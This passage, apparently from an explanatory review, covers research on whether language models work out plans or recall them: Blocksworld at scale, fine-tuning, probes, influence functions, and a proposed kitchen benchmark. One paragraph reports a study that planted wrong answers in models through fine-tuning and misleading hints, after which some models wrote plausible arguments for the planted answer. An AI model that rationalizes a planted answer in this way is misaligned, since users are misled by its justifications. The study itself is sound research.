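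More time to reason might help with this. Chris Hay, another IBM researcher, says that the models that fail are usually small or have their "thinking" switched off. In Wunderlich's trial, the reasoning version of Grok 4.1 was right eight times out of ten and the ordinary version was never right, but Perplexity's Sonar Reasoning Pro was never right either. Li and colleagues didn't vary the amount of reasoning on their pairs, so it's unclear whether more reasoning would make a model better at noticing when a condition applies or only more inclined to say "drive".

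## Larger problems, restated problems and evidence from inside the model

Tests with renamed problems, strange rules and hidden conditions show how a model responds to altered tasks. Researchers have also made tasks much larger without changing their rules, since nobody is likely to have written down a plan for moving a hundred particular blocks. Others have trained a model on some domains and tested it on new ones, examined the numbers a model computes while it plans, or traced its answers to its training data.

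### Blocksworld as a graph

Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, tested Gemini 3 Pro on Blocksworld problems with up to 207 towers, and on others with towers nearly 1,000 blocks high, to see whether its plans were the shortest possible as well as valid. Each prompt contained the rules in PDDL, one solved example and the new problem. It listed the facts in shuffled order, so the model had to work out which blocks formed a tower from lines scattered through a long list.

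In most of these problems, each tower contains at most one goal block, and the task is to stack the goal blocks on one another in a given order. The length of the shortest plan is then easy to calculate. Every block on top of a goal block has to move out of the way, which takes two actions (unstack it and put it down). The goal block at the bottom of the new stack stays where it is, and each of the others takes two more actions to lift and stack. The total is

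*C* = Σ 2 · depth(*b*) + 2(*n* − 1),

where *n* is the number of goal blocks, depth(*b*) is the number of blocks on top of goal block *b*, and the sum covers all the goal blocks. In one of the smallest problems, 50 blocks stand in six towers and the goal is to have b3 on b16. Seven blocks cover b3 and three cover b16, so the shortest plan has 14 + 6 + 2 = 22 steps.

The researchers then restated each problem as a task about a graph, a set of points (nodes) joined by arrows (edges):

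| Blocksworld | Graph version |
|---|---|
| The table | A root node, R |
| The hand | A transfer node, T, with room for one outgoing edge |
| B is on A | An edge from A to B |
| B is clear | B is a leaf, with no outgoing edges |
| Unstack B from A | Delete the edge from A to B and add one from T to B |
| Stack B on A | Delete the edge from T to B and add one from A to B |

Each tower becomes a separate path leading away from the root. A valid plan in one version translates step by step into a valid plan in the other. The graph version goes further than renaming because it replaces the whole description and never mentions blocks, towers or stacking. But a model has some relevant world knowledge here too, because words like "leaf", "parent" and "root" are common in programming, where programs routinely remove leaves before their parents.

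### How often Gemini succeeded

In their main text, Bohnet and colleagues report that Gemini found shortest plans for problems with more than 100 goal blocks. On the graph version, they say, failures began at around 90 goal blocks and became constant after 150. They also give a success rate of about 58% for this series of problems, and the same rate for a harder series with two goal blocks in each tower. The counts in their appendix are lower:

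| Series | Problems | Blocksworld: valid | Blocksworld: shortest | Graph: valid | Graph: shortest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More and more towers, one goal block in each | 43 | 14 | 9 | 13 | 5 |
| Taller and taller towers, one goal block in all | 48 | 13 | 13 | 14 | 14 |
| Everything larger at once | 33 | 16 | 16 | 14 | 14 |
| Two goal blocks in each tower | 50 | 18 | 5 | not reported | not reported |

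Fourteen of 43 is 33% and 18 of 50 is 36%, so neither matches the 58%. The main text's rates for shortest plans, 21% and 10%, do agree with the appendix.

These percentages depend heavily on how many very large problems the researchers included, so the point where failures start is more useful. The appendix lists 20 of the 43 problems in the first series. With ordinary blocks, Gemini solved every listed problem up to 84 goal blocks, failed at 89 and 99, and solved one with 104 in the minimum 766 steps. It failed on everything larger. All 14 of its successes are in the list, so it must also have failed the 23 unlisted problems, whatever their sizes. On the graph version, it failed problems with only 29 and 34 goal blocks, well below the 90 given in the main text.

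Bohnet and colleagues describe a sudden switch from shortest plans to complete failure. That fits the second and third series, in which every valid plan was a shortest one, but not the first. In the first series, for example, Gemini wrote a valid plan of 456 steps for a problem with 34 goal blocks, when 268 steps would have been enough.

In the series that made everything larger at once, 12 of the 19 invalid graph plans had exactly as many steps as the shortest valid plan. Gemini probably used the right method for these but made a slip, perhaps by naming the wrong node. A plan partly recalled from another problem would be unlikely to have exactly the right length.

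Two classical planners did much worse. One of them, LAMA, solved only five problems in the first series. But the researchers stopped both planners after 60 seconds, and the problems are easier for a solver that digs out the goal blocks one at a time, starting with the lowest in the new stack. Each tower contains only one goal block, so even as the problems get longer, the subgoals never interfere with each other as they do in the three-block problem.

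Putting two goal blocks in each tower does tangle them, because the shortest plan has to move some straight from the old tower to the new one without setting them on the table. Gemini still produced valid plans, but most were longer than necessary. With eight and ten towers, LAMA found the shortest plans, while Gemini's were 31% and 25% longer. Bohnet and colleagues think Gemini fell back on a less efficient way of clearing the towers. This resembles the table-first strategy that Corrêa and colleagues saw in Gemini 3.1 Pro.

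### Simulation or a mental map

Bohnet and colleagues offer two hypotheses about how Gemini did this. The first is "active algorithmic simulation", in which the model works through the problem step by step, using its reasoning tokens as working memory. In the 50-block problem, the available summary of its reasoning lists the seven blocks above b3, then the three above b16, and then the actions that clear them. Across all series, successful plans took about 47 reasoning tokens per step of the shortest plan.

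The second hypothesis, "geometric memory", is that the model might build an internal map while reading the shuffled facts, with blocks from the same tower close together. It could then find the right tower directly instead of searching the list. The two hypotheses are compatible, since a model could use the map to find the tower and still simulate the moves. Bohnet and colleagues consider the evidence for simulation strong. They leave the map as an open question because they couldn't examine Gemini's internal numbers. Earlier research had found such maps only for graphs that a model learned in training, not for graphs it read in a prompt.

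The steady rate of 47 tokens per step rules out that Gemini was trying many different orders and backing out of dead ends, since the number of tokens should then have grown faster than the length of the plan. But a fixed routine repeated for each block would also produce a steady rate. Bohnet and colleagues distinguish simulation, which tracks which facts are true after each step, from following a script such as "unstack all", and they say they can't rule out the repeated use of a pattern. Gemini may well have recalled the general method, but it had to get the details of each plan, such as which seven blocks were on top of b3, from the description.

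### Ten domains in training and two new ones

A model that has learned a planning method for one domain may have no method for another. This is hard to test with a commercial model, because outsiders don't know which domains its training covered. In *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning*, Belcamino, Attolino and colleagues (2026) controlled the fine-tuning domains themselves. They fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B, a small model with 1.7 billion parameters, on 40,000 problems with solutions, divided equally among ten planning-competition domains. A classical planner generated the solutions.

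The model then produced valid plans for 82.9% of 1,000 new problems from the same ten domains. It solved 90% of the Blocksworld problems, far more than GPT-3 had after Valmeekam and colleagues fine-tuned it. But the small model solved none of the 500 problems from Rover and Briefcase, two domains absent from the training data.

The researchers also trained three variants. In the first, every problem had its own set of meaningless names, in training as well as in the test. The second wrote plans in a more compact format, without time stamps or brackets. The third started from a partly trained version of the second and learned from VAL's verdicts on its own plans. The table gives the percentage of valid plans:

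| Domain | Original | Meaningless names | Compact format | Trained on VAL's verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the ten trained domains | 82.9 | 71.4 | 72.2 | 78.1 |
| Blocksworld | 90 | 100 | 4 | 92 |
| Maintenance | 98 | 0 | 99 | 98 |
| Parking | 56 | 45 | 62 | 14 |
| Satellite | 16 | 13 | 16 | 34 |
| Rover and Briefcase (new) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Removing the brackets can't make a Blocksworld problem harder to plan, so the fall from 90% to 4% suggests that what the model learned was closely tied to how a plan is formatted. The exact size of the fall is less informative, because each result comes from a single training run and the original model's Blocksworld score went from 96% to 50% and back to 90% over three rounds of training.

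On the new domains, the model wrote correct PDDL with the right kinds of objects in each action, and it seldom broke a precondition. It failed by going round in loops or taking permitted actions that brought it no closer to the goal. A model repeating old plans might be expected to make different errors. This model had apparently learned something general about which actions a description allows, but not how to choose among them in an unfamiliar domain. Training on VAL's verdicts didn't help with this, perhaps partly because a plan that ran correctly but missed the goal still earned a small reward.

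Belcamino and colleagues don't extend their 0% result to all fine-tuned models, and there are good reasons not to extend it to the strongest ones. Their model was tiny, and ten domains may be too few to reveal what planning problems have in common. It had also learned to output only the plan, so it couldn't try out and retract steps in reasoning text. Gemini 3.1 Pro, by contrast, solved a third of the tasks with random names even in Rovers, its weakest unrecognized domain.

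### Legal moves and reachable goals

The small model's tendency to make legal but aimless moves fits the two planning abilities that Huang and colleagues found. They call judging single actions "operational reasoning" and judging what is reachable "structural enumeration". They tested 11 fairly small open models in up to three ways: answering directly, reasoning step by step, and working as agents that kept files of the states they had visited and the dead ends they had found.

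The statistical evidence for two abilities is sound but not overwhelming. A formula with one ability correctly predicted 84.7% of the held-out answers, and a formula with two predicted 86.1%. Using three or four abilities added almost nothing. A two-ability formula that let strength in one ability make up for weakness in the other did no better than the one-ability formula.

The differences between the abilities are more persuasive. Only operational reasoning clearly improved with model size and longer reasoning, and keeping files did no better overall than ordinary step-by-step reasoning for seven of the eight models that could use them properly. Accuracy also depended heavily on the form of the question. On questions about which actions could ever become possible, models that reasoned step by step were right 63% of the time when answering yes or no, where guessing would score about 50%,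 but only 3% of the time when they had to produce the answer themselves.

Huang and colleagues then gave Qwen3.5-27B a complete and correct list of what could be reached. It scored 70% on questions about reachability, compared with 57% using step-by-step reasoning. When it had to write a program to produce the list, it scored only 35%, mostly because it described the problem to the program incorrectly. A list altered to support the wrong answer lowered its accuracy by 23 percentage points compared with no list, while irrelevant text of the same length made no difference. The model could therefore use such a list to some extent, but it was bad at producing one.

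A model with this profile can check a remembered plan, or carry out a routine like Gemini's, because both mostly require following the effects of one action after another. It will have more trouble reaching a goal with no obvious route, or showing that a goal is impossible. This weakness doesn't prove that the model recalls its plans, because classical planners also avoid listing every reachable state. There are usually far too many, so these planners use estimates to choose which ones to explore.

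### What probes find

Questions and plans show only what a model writes. Inside the model, each layer produces a long list of numbers for each token, called the hidden state. Researchers can train a small separate program, called a probe, to predict a fact from these numbers. A linear probe only computes a weighted sum of them. If a probe this simple can predict whether a block is clear, the hidden state must contain that information in an accessible form.

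In *A Close Look At World Model Recovery in Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners*, Emami, Qiang and Graf (2026) probed Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model they had fine-tuned on plans for Blocksworld and a simplified Logistics domain. They let the model write a plan and stopped at a random step. Then they appended every action that could be written at that point, whether or not the rules allowed it, and recorded the hidden states. Valid actions often made up less than a tenth of the total, so the researchers used the F1 score, which a probe can't raise by always answering "invalid".

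From the middle layers onwards, the probes separated valid from invalid actions almost perfectly. Other probes, for individual facts about the state, always detected whether the hand was empty but were poor at identifying which block was on which. The model had learned this much from sequences of actions alone, without ever receiving a list of valid actions or a description of the state after each step.

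What the model wrote was a different matter. Emami and colleagues compared three kinds of training data: random walks, which are sequences of valid actions picked by chance; random walks that never return to an earlier state; and plans from a classical planner. They checked how often the model gave every valid next action a higher probability than every invalid one, and then tested whether it could solve problems with more blocks than the three to five it had trained on:

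| Training data | All valid actions ranked first, 3–5 blocks | Goal reached, 6 blocks | Goal reached, 8 blocks | Goal reached, 10 blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random walks | 80% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Random walks without repeated states | 36% | 53% | 6% | 0% |
| Plans from a classical planner | 9% | 59% | 14% | 6% |

The model trained on random walks was by far the best at telling valid actions from invalid ones, but it never reached a goal with six or more blocks, even though 72% of its six-block plans contained only valid actions. Its training walks were only two to five steps long, so it may never have learned to plan further ahead. Still, the pattern matches the wandering in Rover and Briefcase, which involved a different model.

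The probes for valid actions stayed accurate on the larger problems, even where planning had collapsed. The main limitation of probes is that they can show that the hidden states contain information, but the model's later computation might not use it. The probes may also have detected something simpler than the full arrangement of blocks. Just after the hand has lifted a block, the only valid actions are to put that block down or stack it somewhere, so a probe could get many cases right from a trace of the previous action, without any record of where the other blocks are. Emami and colleagues say that they did not test whether the representations they found play any part in the model's planning.

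Huang and colleagues found a similar gap between what their models represented and what they wrote. When they asked models whether a suggested answer to a planning question was correct, the models were right 50% of the time, while a probe on their hidden states was right 66% of the time. In 32% of all cases, the probe was right and the model was wrong. The gap was widest on questions about the effects of actions, where the probe was right 88% of the time. The probe was right only about 58% of the time on questions about which actions could ever become possible, so the models had less information to use on those questions.

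To find out whether a model uses a representation, researchers have to change the representation and see whether the model's behavior changes. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* does this with QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, solving Blocksworld with 15 sets of misleading or meaningless names. "Attack" in one version and "illuminate" in another both meant "pick up", and the model's hidden states for the two words became more alike as it reasoned, until the similarity levelled off after about 7,000 tokens. When the researchers took hidden states from late in successful attempts and inserted them early in new ones, accuracy rose from about 33% to as much as 43%. The representations that develop during reasoning therefore help the model solve the problem, as the paper concludes.

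A model could still use these representations either to derive a plan or to recall a familiar one. When the names were random strings, QwQ-32B openly recognized Blocksworld and translated the names, and it then needed only about 2,000 tokens instead of the usual 15,000 to 20,000. The researchers saw no such recognition with the other names, which they take as a sign that the model was working out a solution in those cases.

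Some researchers have looked for a general internal sign of reasoning. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) accepts an earlier finding that a single direction in a model's hidden states (a particular weighted sum of their values) can separate questions that call for reasoning from questions that call for a fact. The paper describes this direction as sorting inputs, so a Blocksworld problem might fall on the reasoning side because it looks like a puzzle, even if the model then recalled the plan.

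### Tracing an answer to its training data

The most direct way to show that a model retrieved an answer would be to find the answer's source in the training data. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* with two of Cohere's Command R models, which have 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. Each model answered 40 factual questions, such as the height of the tallest mountain, and 40 simple mathematical ones, such as the slope of a line between two points. The researchers then estimated how much each of 5 million training documents had contributed to each answer.

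Retraining a model without each document in turn would be impossibly expensive, so they used an approximation called an influence function:

influence of document *x* = −∇*f*(θ)ᵀ **H**⁻¹ ∇*L*(*x*, θ).

Here θ is the model's parameters, *L*(*x*, θ) measures how badly the model predicts the document *x*, and *f*(θ) measures how badly it predicts the answer it gave. ∇ gives the direction in which a quantity increases fastest as the parameters change, and **H** describes how the overall training error curves around the current parameters. Roughly, a document has a large influence if learning from it changes the parameters in a way that also affects the answer.

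The answers to factual questions appeared in the 500 most influential documents in 55% of cases for the smaller model and 30% for the larger. For the mathematical questions, the figures were 7% and 0%, even though some of the answers and intermediate steps were elsewhere in the 5 million documents. The documents that most influenced the mathematical answers tended to show how to do that kind of problem. For all 20 slope questions, the larger model's top 100 documents included text or code explaining how to calculate a slope. A document that influenced the answer to one slope question also tended to influence the others, even when the numbers differed. Ruis and colleagues concluded that the models were applying a procedure learned from many examples rather than retrieving an answer.

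They searched only a sample of the training data and left out the later fine-tuning stage. They acknowledge that the models might have relied on rare documents outside the sample, though they think this unlikely for sums as simple as (7 − 4) × 7. The more recent *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning, One Token at a Time* (2025) estimates how much each individual token of a model's reasoning follows from word sequences common in training. It separates the influence of the immediately preceding words from that of the prompt and of the model's earlier output. According to a summary by Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) in *Reasoning or Retrieval?*, the immediately preceding words were the main source of errors that spread through a chain of reasoning.

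The distinction Ruis and colleagues draw is clear in arithmetic, where the procedure is a formula and the answer is a number. It is much less clear for everyday plans, where the answer is itself a procedure. If the most influential document for the milk problem were instructions for getting milk out of a fridge, it would contain both the procedure and the answer. For a Blocksworld problem with 100 goal blocks, however, the same method should show whether a model had learned from general explanations of how to rearrange towers or from particular solved problems.

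Procedures can also help a model that retrieves them explicitly. *Procedural Knowledge at Scale Improves Reasoning* (2026) describes a system that extracts procedures from earlier reasoning texts, stores them, and supplies relevant ones to a reasoning model as it works on a new problem. The system improved several open models' performance in mathematics, science and coding. Retrieval and reasoning can contribute to the same answer here, as with PRIAR, the planner that adapted old plans.

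### When thinking helps memory

A long chain of reasoning doesn't necessarily mean that a model worked its answer out, because reasoning can also help it recall facts. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested three models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning switched on and off. They asked factual questions that leave nothing to work out, such as the year in which someone entered a hall of fame. Reasoning helped all three models, and it helped more when a model had many attempts. With 100 attempts at each question, it sometimes nearly doubled the share of questions that a model got right at least once.

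Part of the benefit had nothing to do with what the reasoning said. The researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think." repeated until it was just as long, and had the model answer again:

| Gemini 2.5 Flash, one attempt | SimpleQA-Verified | EntityQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 20.6% | 45.7% |
| "Let me think." repeated | 26.2% | 55.4% |
| Ordinary reasoning | 27.9% | 56.9% |

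Each extra token gives a model another round of computation before it has to answer, and Gemini evidently used those rounds to recall facts it couldn't recall immediately. Writing the sentence only once helped less than repeating it, so the length mattered. On single attempts, the meaningless text provided most of the gain, but over many attempts it helped clearly less than real reasoning.

The rest of the benefit came from recalling related facts. Asked for the tenth king of Nepal, Gemini answered wrongly without reasoning. With reasoning, it listed the kings in order and answered correctly. It also answered correctly with reasoning switched off when the researchers gave it the other kings from its own list. But false facts in the reasoning made wrong answers more likely. On SimpleQA-Verified, 41% of answers were right when every fact in the reasoning was correct, and 26% when at least one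 was false. Some of that gap arises because hard questions produce more of both false facts and wrong answers, but a smaller gap remained when the researchers compared attempts at the same question.

A model can also recall an answer first and then write reasoning to support it. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned open reasoning models to associate particular multiple-choice questions with wrong answers. In a separate test, they inserted a misleading hint at the end of the model's reasoning, such as a remark that an expert favored another option. Either change could alter the final answer. When the planted memory and the hint conflicted, some answers matched the memory and others matched the hint, so both influenced the same models. Memory had less effect in mathematics and logic, in larger models, and in models trained by reinforcement learning. Models trained to imitate another model's reasoning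 were more likely to write a plausible argument for the planted answer.

None of these questions involved planning, but the results affect how we should interpret the length of reasoning texts in planning studies. Gemini 3.1 Pro and o1 both reasoned for longer when random strings replaced familiar names. They might have been tracking unfamiliar facts or searching their memories for a problem with the same structure. Bohnet and colleagues measured 47 tokens of reasoning per step, which is harder to explain as an aid to memory. Gemini's reasoning grew in proportion to the number of moves, and at that rate its 766-step plan would have taken about 36,000 tokens. On SimpleQA-Verified, the benefit of meaningless text peaked at about 2,000 tokens and then declined.

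## How to design a test that separates the two

Most of the studies described so far change one thing about a planning problem, such as its names or one of its rules. An experiment that made both changes to the same problems could separate some effects that a single change mixes together. A simple example set in a small kitchen illustrates how this would work.

### Changing one word

Suppose the fridge starts open with the milk inside, and the goal is to have the milk on the table and the fridge closed. In ordinary life, you take the milk, close the fridge and put the milk down. Now change one word in the rule for taking things out, so that the fridge must be closed instead of open. The correct plan becomes:

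| Step | Preconditions to check | Facts true afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Start | none | milk in fridge, fridge open, hand empty |
| 1. Close the fridge | fridge open: holds | milk in fridge, fridge closed, hand empty |
| 2. Take the milk | milk in fridge, fridge closed, hand empty: all hold | holding milk, fridge closed |
| 3. Put the milk on the table | holding milk: holds | milk on table, fridge closed, hand empty |

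The familiar plan fails at its first step. No plan works under both rules, because the fridge must be either open or closed when the person takes the milk out.

The fridge starts open so that both versions need the same three actions, in a different order. If it started closed, the altered rule would cut the shortest plan from four steps to two, and a model might do better just because the plan was shorter.

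### Two tasks and five descriptions

Fetching one carton of milk is too easy to reveal much, so the experiment uses two longer tasks. In the fetching task, milk, butter and cheese stand separately in the open fridge, and the goal is to have all three on the table with the fridge closed. In the stacking task, the butter is on top of the milk in the fridge and the cheese is on the table. The goal is a pile with the milk on the cheese and the cheese on the butter, again with the fridge closed. This is the three-block problem with a fridge door added. In both tasks, the person has one free hand and can't take an item with something on top of it.

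| Task | Shortest plan, ordinary rule | Shortest plan, altered rule |
|---|---|---|
| Fetching | take each thing and put it on the table; close the fridge | close the fridge; take each thing and put it on the table |
| Stacking | take the butter, put it on the table, take the cheese, put it on the butter, take the milk, put it on the cheese, close the fridge | close the fridge, then the other six steps in the same order |

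All four plans have seven steps, so a model has the same number of chances to make a mistake in each. They differ in how much the order of the steps matters. Under the ordinary rule, the fetching task has 12 shortest plans and the stacking task has two. The altered rule reduces these to six and one. Length alone would be a poor guide to difficulty. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues note this about their own tasks, where long plans in Gripper, a domain about carrying balls, repeat a simple pattern, while short Blocksworld plans involve subgoals that interfere with each other.

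Each task then comes with five versions of the domain description. They differ as follows in the rule for taking something out of the fridge:

| Description | Rule for taking something out |
|---|---|
| Absent | none given |
| Ordinary | the fridge must be open |
| Ordinary, renamed | to "blick" a thing, "tov" must hold |
| Contradictory | the fridge must be closed |
| Contradictory, renamed | to "blick" a thing, "rell" must hold |

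The first version still names the actions and mentions the free hand, since nobody could guess those. A program grades the answers to it by the ordinary rules. The other four versions all include the same sentence saying that the rules are complete and may differ from real life, so that the model has no reason to treat the strange rule as a typo.

The last version doesn't conflict with common sense unless the model works out that "rell" means the fridge is closed. It therefore serves as a control, showing how hard the altered problem is without that conflict.

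### What three idealized systems would do

The first idealized system only recalls stored routines, one for each everyday goal. It runs them one after another and ignores the description. The second only follows stated rules and has no knowledge of kitchens. The third uses world knowledge to fill gaps, but a stated rule overrides that knowledge. Each system applies its method without error.

| Description | Fetching: recall only | Fetching: rules only | Fetching: both | Stacking: recall only | Stacking: rules only | Stacking: both |
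|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | valid | no plan | valid | fails at step 5 | no plan | valid |
| Ordinary | valid | valid | valid | fails at step 5 | valid | valid |
| Ordinary, renamed | no plan | valid | valid | no plan | valid | valid |
| Contradictory | fails at step 1 | valid | valid | fails at step 1 | valid | valid |
| Contradictory, renamed | no plan | valid | valid | no plan | valid | valid |

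All three systems succeed at fetching under the ordinary description, the combination most like an everyday planning benchmark. In the stacking task, the recalling system first puts the milk on the cheese, then at step 5 tries to take the cheese from under the milk. It would succeed if it had stored a plan for that exact pile.

The two systems that use the rules behave differently only when no rules are given. Once the description is complete, a system that combines knowledge and rules perfectly gains nothing from its knowledge. But real models make mistakes, and knowledge can prevent some of them or cause others, so a tester has to compare success rates.

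### What the differences between cells estimate

The success rates below are invented, to show the arithmetic for one imaginary model:

| Description | Fetching (illustrative) | Stacking (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | 88% | 30% |
| Ordinary | 96% | 70% |
| Ordinary, renamed | 80% | 46% |
| Contradictory | 66% | 48% |
| Contradictory, renamed | 74% | 40% |

Let *b* be the model's success rate with readable names and no help or hindrance from world knowledge. Let *k* be the help from knowledge that agrees with the rules, *h* the harm from knowledge that conflicts with them, *n* the cost of strange names, and *d* any extra difficulty of the altered problem. If these effects simply add up, the four versions with rules give

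ordinary = *b* + *k*
ordinary, renamed = *b* − *n*
contradictory = *b* − *h* − *d*
contradictory, renamed = *b* − *n* − *d*.

Subtracting one from another isolates some of the effects:

| Difference | What it estimates | Fetching (illustrative) | Stacking (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary − absent | what stating the rules adds | 8 points | 40 points |
| Ordinary − ordinary, renamed | *k* + *n* | 16 | 24 |
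| Contradictory − contradictory, renamed | *n* − *h* | −8 | 8 |
| Ordinary, renamed − contradictory, renamed | *d* | 6 | 6 |
| Second row − third row | *k* + *h* | 24 | 16 |

The last row suggests that the imaginary model relies less on world knowledge in stacking than in fetching. The second row, the usual loss after renaming, might suggest the opposite because it is larger for stacking. Four equations can't determine five unknowns, but if knowledge helps as much when it is right as it hurts when it is wrong (*k* = *h*), then knowledge adds 12 points in fetching and 8 in stacking, while strange names subtract 4 points in fetching and 16 in stacking. The larger loss in stacking would then come from the names.

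The assumption that *k* = *h* could easily be false, and a tester who doesn't accept it can report only the sum. The effects also may not be additive. A model that already solves 96% of the problems has little room to improve, so the fetching task may understate how much knowledge helps. The model may also have known the rules already, so a small value in the first row doesn't mean that it ignored them.

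The most direct measure of whether a model uses the rules is the share of problems, written in readable words, that it solves under both the ordinary and the altered rule. A system that always gives the same answer scores zero, as in the paired prompts about walking or driving. The tester has to count the pairs because the average success rates don't determine this share. In the illustrative stacking results, success rates of 70% and 48% are compatible with the model solving both versions of anywhere from 18% to 48% of the problems.

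### Grading the plans

Planning researchers have published guidelines that cover much of what such a test needs. Corrêa and colleagues followed those in *Make Planning Research Rigorous Again!* (Katz, Kokel and colleagues, 2025). The revised version, published at a machine learning conference as *Position* (2026), warns against benchmarks that combine language comprehension, formatting, tool use and planning in a single score. It recommends controlled variants that isolate each skill. The five descriptions are such variants.

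A language model can't guarantee that its plans are valid, so Katz and colleagues want a separate validator to check every plan. They have seen researchers build the check into the code for a particular task and forget to test whether each action was on the list of allowed actions. For renamed problems, Debnath and colleagues' program rejects any action that doesn't use the new names, translates the rest back into the original names, and executes the plan under the original rules, so renamed and familiar plans get the same test.

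Some researchers use another language model as the judge. *Position* accepts this for some kinds of question answering but calls it unreliable for planning. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) gives one reason, which is that a judge that couldn't solve the problem may not recognize a correct solution. The researchers had GPT-5-mini judge the same set of GPT-5.4's results three times to measure the uncertainty in its verdicts. A program can check a seven-step kitchen plan without this uncertainty.

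The validator should also record how each plan fails. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues used VAL to identify the first failing step and its unmet preconditions, then sorted the failures by type. When models had to write a whole plan in advance, 89% of the failed plans contained an action whose preconditions didn't hold. The kitchen test should split this category further. Under the altered rule, a model that starts by taking something from the open fridge makes the mistake expected from recalling the familiar plan. A model that closes the fridge but later grabs the cheese from under the milk has followed the altered rule and failed to move the milk first.

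Someone also has to check that the English description matches the formal rules, because a single wrong word in the kitchen test could turn one version of the problem into another. Katz and colleagues found that an early version of one benchmark translated "get-pop", which meant getting a soda in a domain about watching a movie, as "get population of an object". Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues had GPT-5 write their descriptions and checked them by hand.

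Finally, a classical planner should solve every version before any model is tested on it, to confirm that a plan exists and that the altered rule hasn't changed the length of the shortest plan. Obadinma and Zhu ran a solver on each of their renamed problems. They also replaced any duplicate names, which would have made two different facts indistinguishable.

### Problems the model hasn't seen

The test needs more than a few kitchens, because a model may have seen similar problems with their solutions. Katz and colleagues recommend using programs to generate random problems, and such programs already exist for more than 60 planning domains. But two generated problems can differ only in their labels. For example, swapping the butter and the cheese throughout the stacking task changes only the names in the problem and its solution. Adding objects also doesn't guarantee a harder problem. If a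 benchmark has up to 20 blocks but limits plans to 10 steps, a plan can move at most five of them.

New problems in an old domain may still be familiar to a model. Tantakoun, Garey and colleagues observe in *ALPSBench* that chatbots now often reproduce whole domains, such as Blocksworld, without being asked. They wrote 24 new domains by hand and required each to have its own dynamics, because "costuming" an old domain with new names doesn't make it new. The stacking task isn't new by that standard. It helps explain the design, but a real experiment would need several domains that aren't variants of well-known ones.

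*ALPSBench* also suggests a way to produce altered rules in bulk. To test whether models can find faulty actions, Tantakoun and colleagues added, deleted, or reversed a fact in correct actions. A program could make the same kinds of changes to kitchen rules and keep only those that break every ordinary plan but leave a solution of the same length. People would then have to pick out the changes that contradict common sense, since many would be arbitrary.

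Some versions should have no solution. Suppose a second altered rule lets a person close the fridge only while holding something. Together with the first, it makes the fetching task impossible, because everything is in the open fridge and the person can't take any action. The stacking task still has a nine-step plan: pick up the cheese, close the fridge, put the cheese back, and carry on as before. A system that follows the rules should say that only the fetching task is impossible. Impossible tasks also need to vary in difficulty. Of the 22 times that a model in Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues' study correctly identified an impossible task without acting in the environment, 13 involved a single Gripper task in which nobody could pick up a ball.

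### Reading and recognizing the renamed rules

Researchers disagree about whether to use meaningless names. Katz and colleagues warn that such names may themselves impair a language model, which could make renamed domains unsuitable for evaluation. Tantakoun and colleagues required clear terms in every domain. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues gave objects random names but kept the names of actions, because changing those would have tested symbol handling instead of planning in ordinary language. These are good reasons not to treat the score on a renamed problem as a measure of planning ability, but they are weaker objections to comparing it with the score on the original problem. Such a comparison should use several sets of names, since the drop in score varies so much from one set to another.

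The tester still needs to know whether the model understands the rules. Wu and colleagues checked this with an easier question. For the kitchen, it could be whether a person with an empty hand can take the milk from an open fridge right now. The answer is yes under the ordinary rule and no under the altered one, and the same question works with the new names. If a model gets this wrong, its failed plans are weak evidence about its ability to plan.

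A model can answer questions about a task correctly and still plan it badly. DeepSeek-R1 could recover the meanings of most strange names and still fail to plan with them, and Huang and colleagues found that judging a single action is a different ability from working out what is reachable. The tester should therefore report the reading score beside the planning score and not use one to adjust the other.

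The opposite problem is that a model may recognize the kitchen despite the renaming. Corrêa and colleagues looked for this in the reasoning text of Gemini 3.1 Pro, but not every company shows that text. Asking the model afterwards what the rules describe would catch some cases. Comparing the two renamed versions is another check, because a model that recognizes the kitchen and recalls the usual plan will succeed at fetching under the ordinary rule but fail at step 1 under the altered one. That failure would also inflate the estimate of *d* by making the altered problem look harder than it is.

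### Attempts, help and sample size

As in Corrêa and colleagues' study, each model should have one attempt per task, with no tools and no human help. The tester should repeat a run only if a network problem or request limit interrupted it. Automatic retries can hide a model's failed attempts. If a model wrote a valid plan 30% of the time (again an illustrative number) and a validator let it try eight times, it would succeed about 94% of the time. Katz and colleagues accept that systems with retries can be useful, but ask researchers to report the number of model calls, retries and repairs.

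All versions should have the same limit on reasoning tokens, set high enough that even the longer answers to renamed problems rarely reach it.

A model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so a one-attempt test should take several independent samples of each problem, with one attempt per sample. Repeated samples don't replace additional problems, because they share whatever makes that problem easy or hard. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues ran each combination once on 40 solvable tasks and calculated that two prompting methods would have to differ by at least 25 percentage points to pass their statistical test.

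The kitchen test needs even more problems, because the estimate of *k* + *h* combines four success rates, each with its own error. With *m* independent problems in each cell, the standard error of the estimate can be as large as 1/√*m*. That is about 5 percentage points for 400 problems per cell and 16 for 40, which is the same size as the illustrative estimate for stacking. Using the same underlying problems in all four cells should reduce the error.

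### What a good score would leave open

A model that did well in every cell would show that its plans depend on the stated rules, at least for the kinds of changes tested. It could have made those plans by searching through possible actions. It could also have recalled the ordinary plan and moved the step of closing the fridge from the end to the beginning, because the usual first step was no longer allowed. We couldn't tell which from its reasoning text.

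Some altered rules could make it harder to repair a remembered plan. One rule might only move a step, while another might require a plan that shares almost nothing with the familiar one, even though both plans have seven steps. If the model succeeded less often as the correct plan differed more from the familiar one, it would probably be adapting plans from memory. If it succeeded equally often, repair would be a less likely explanation, but the test still couldn't show what the model had computed instead.
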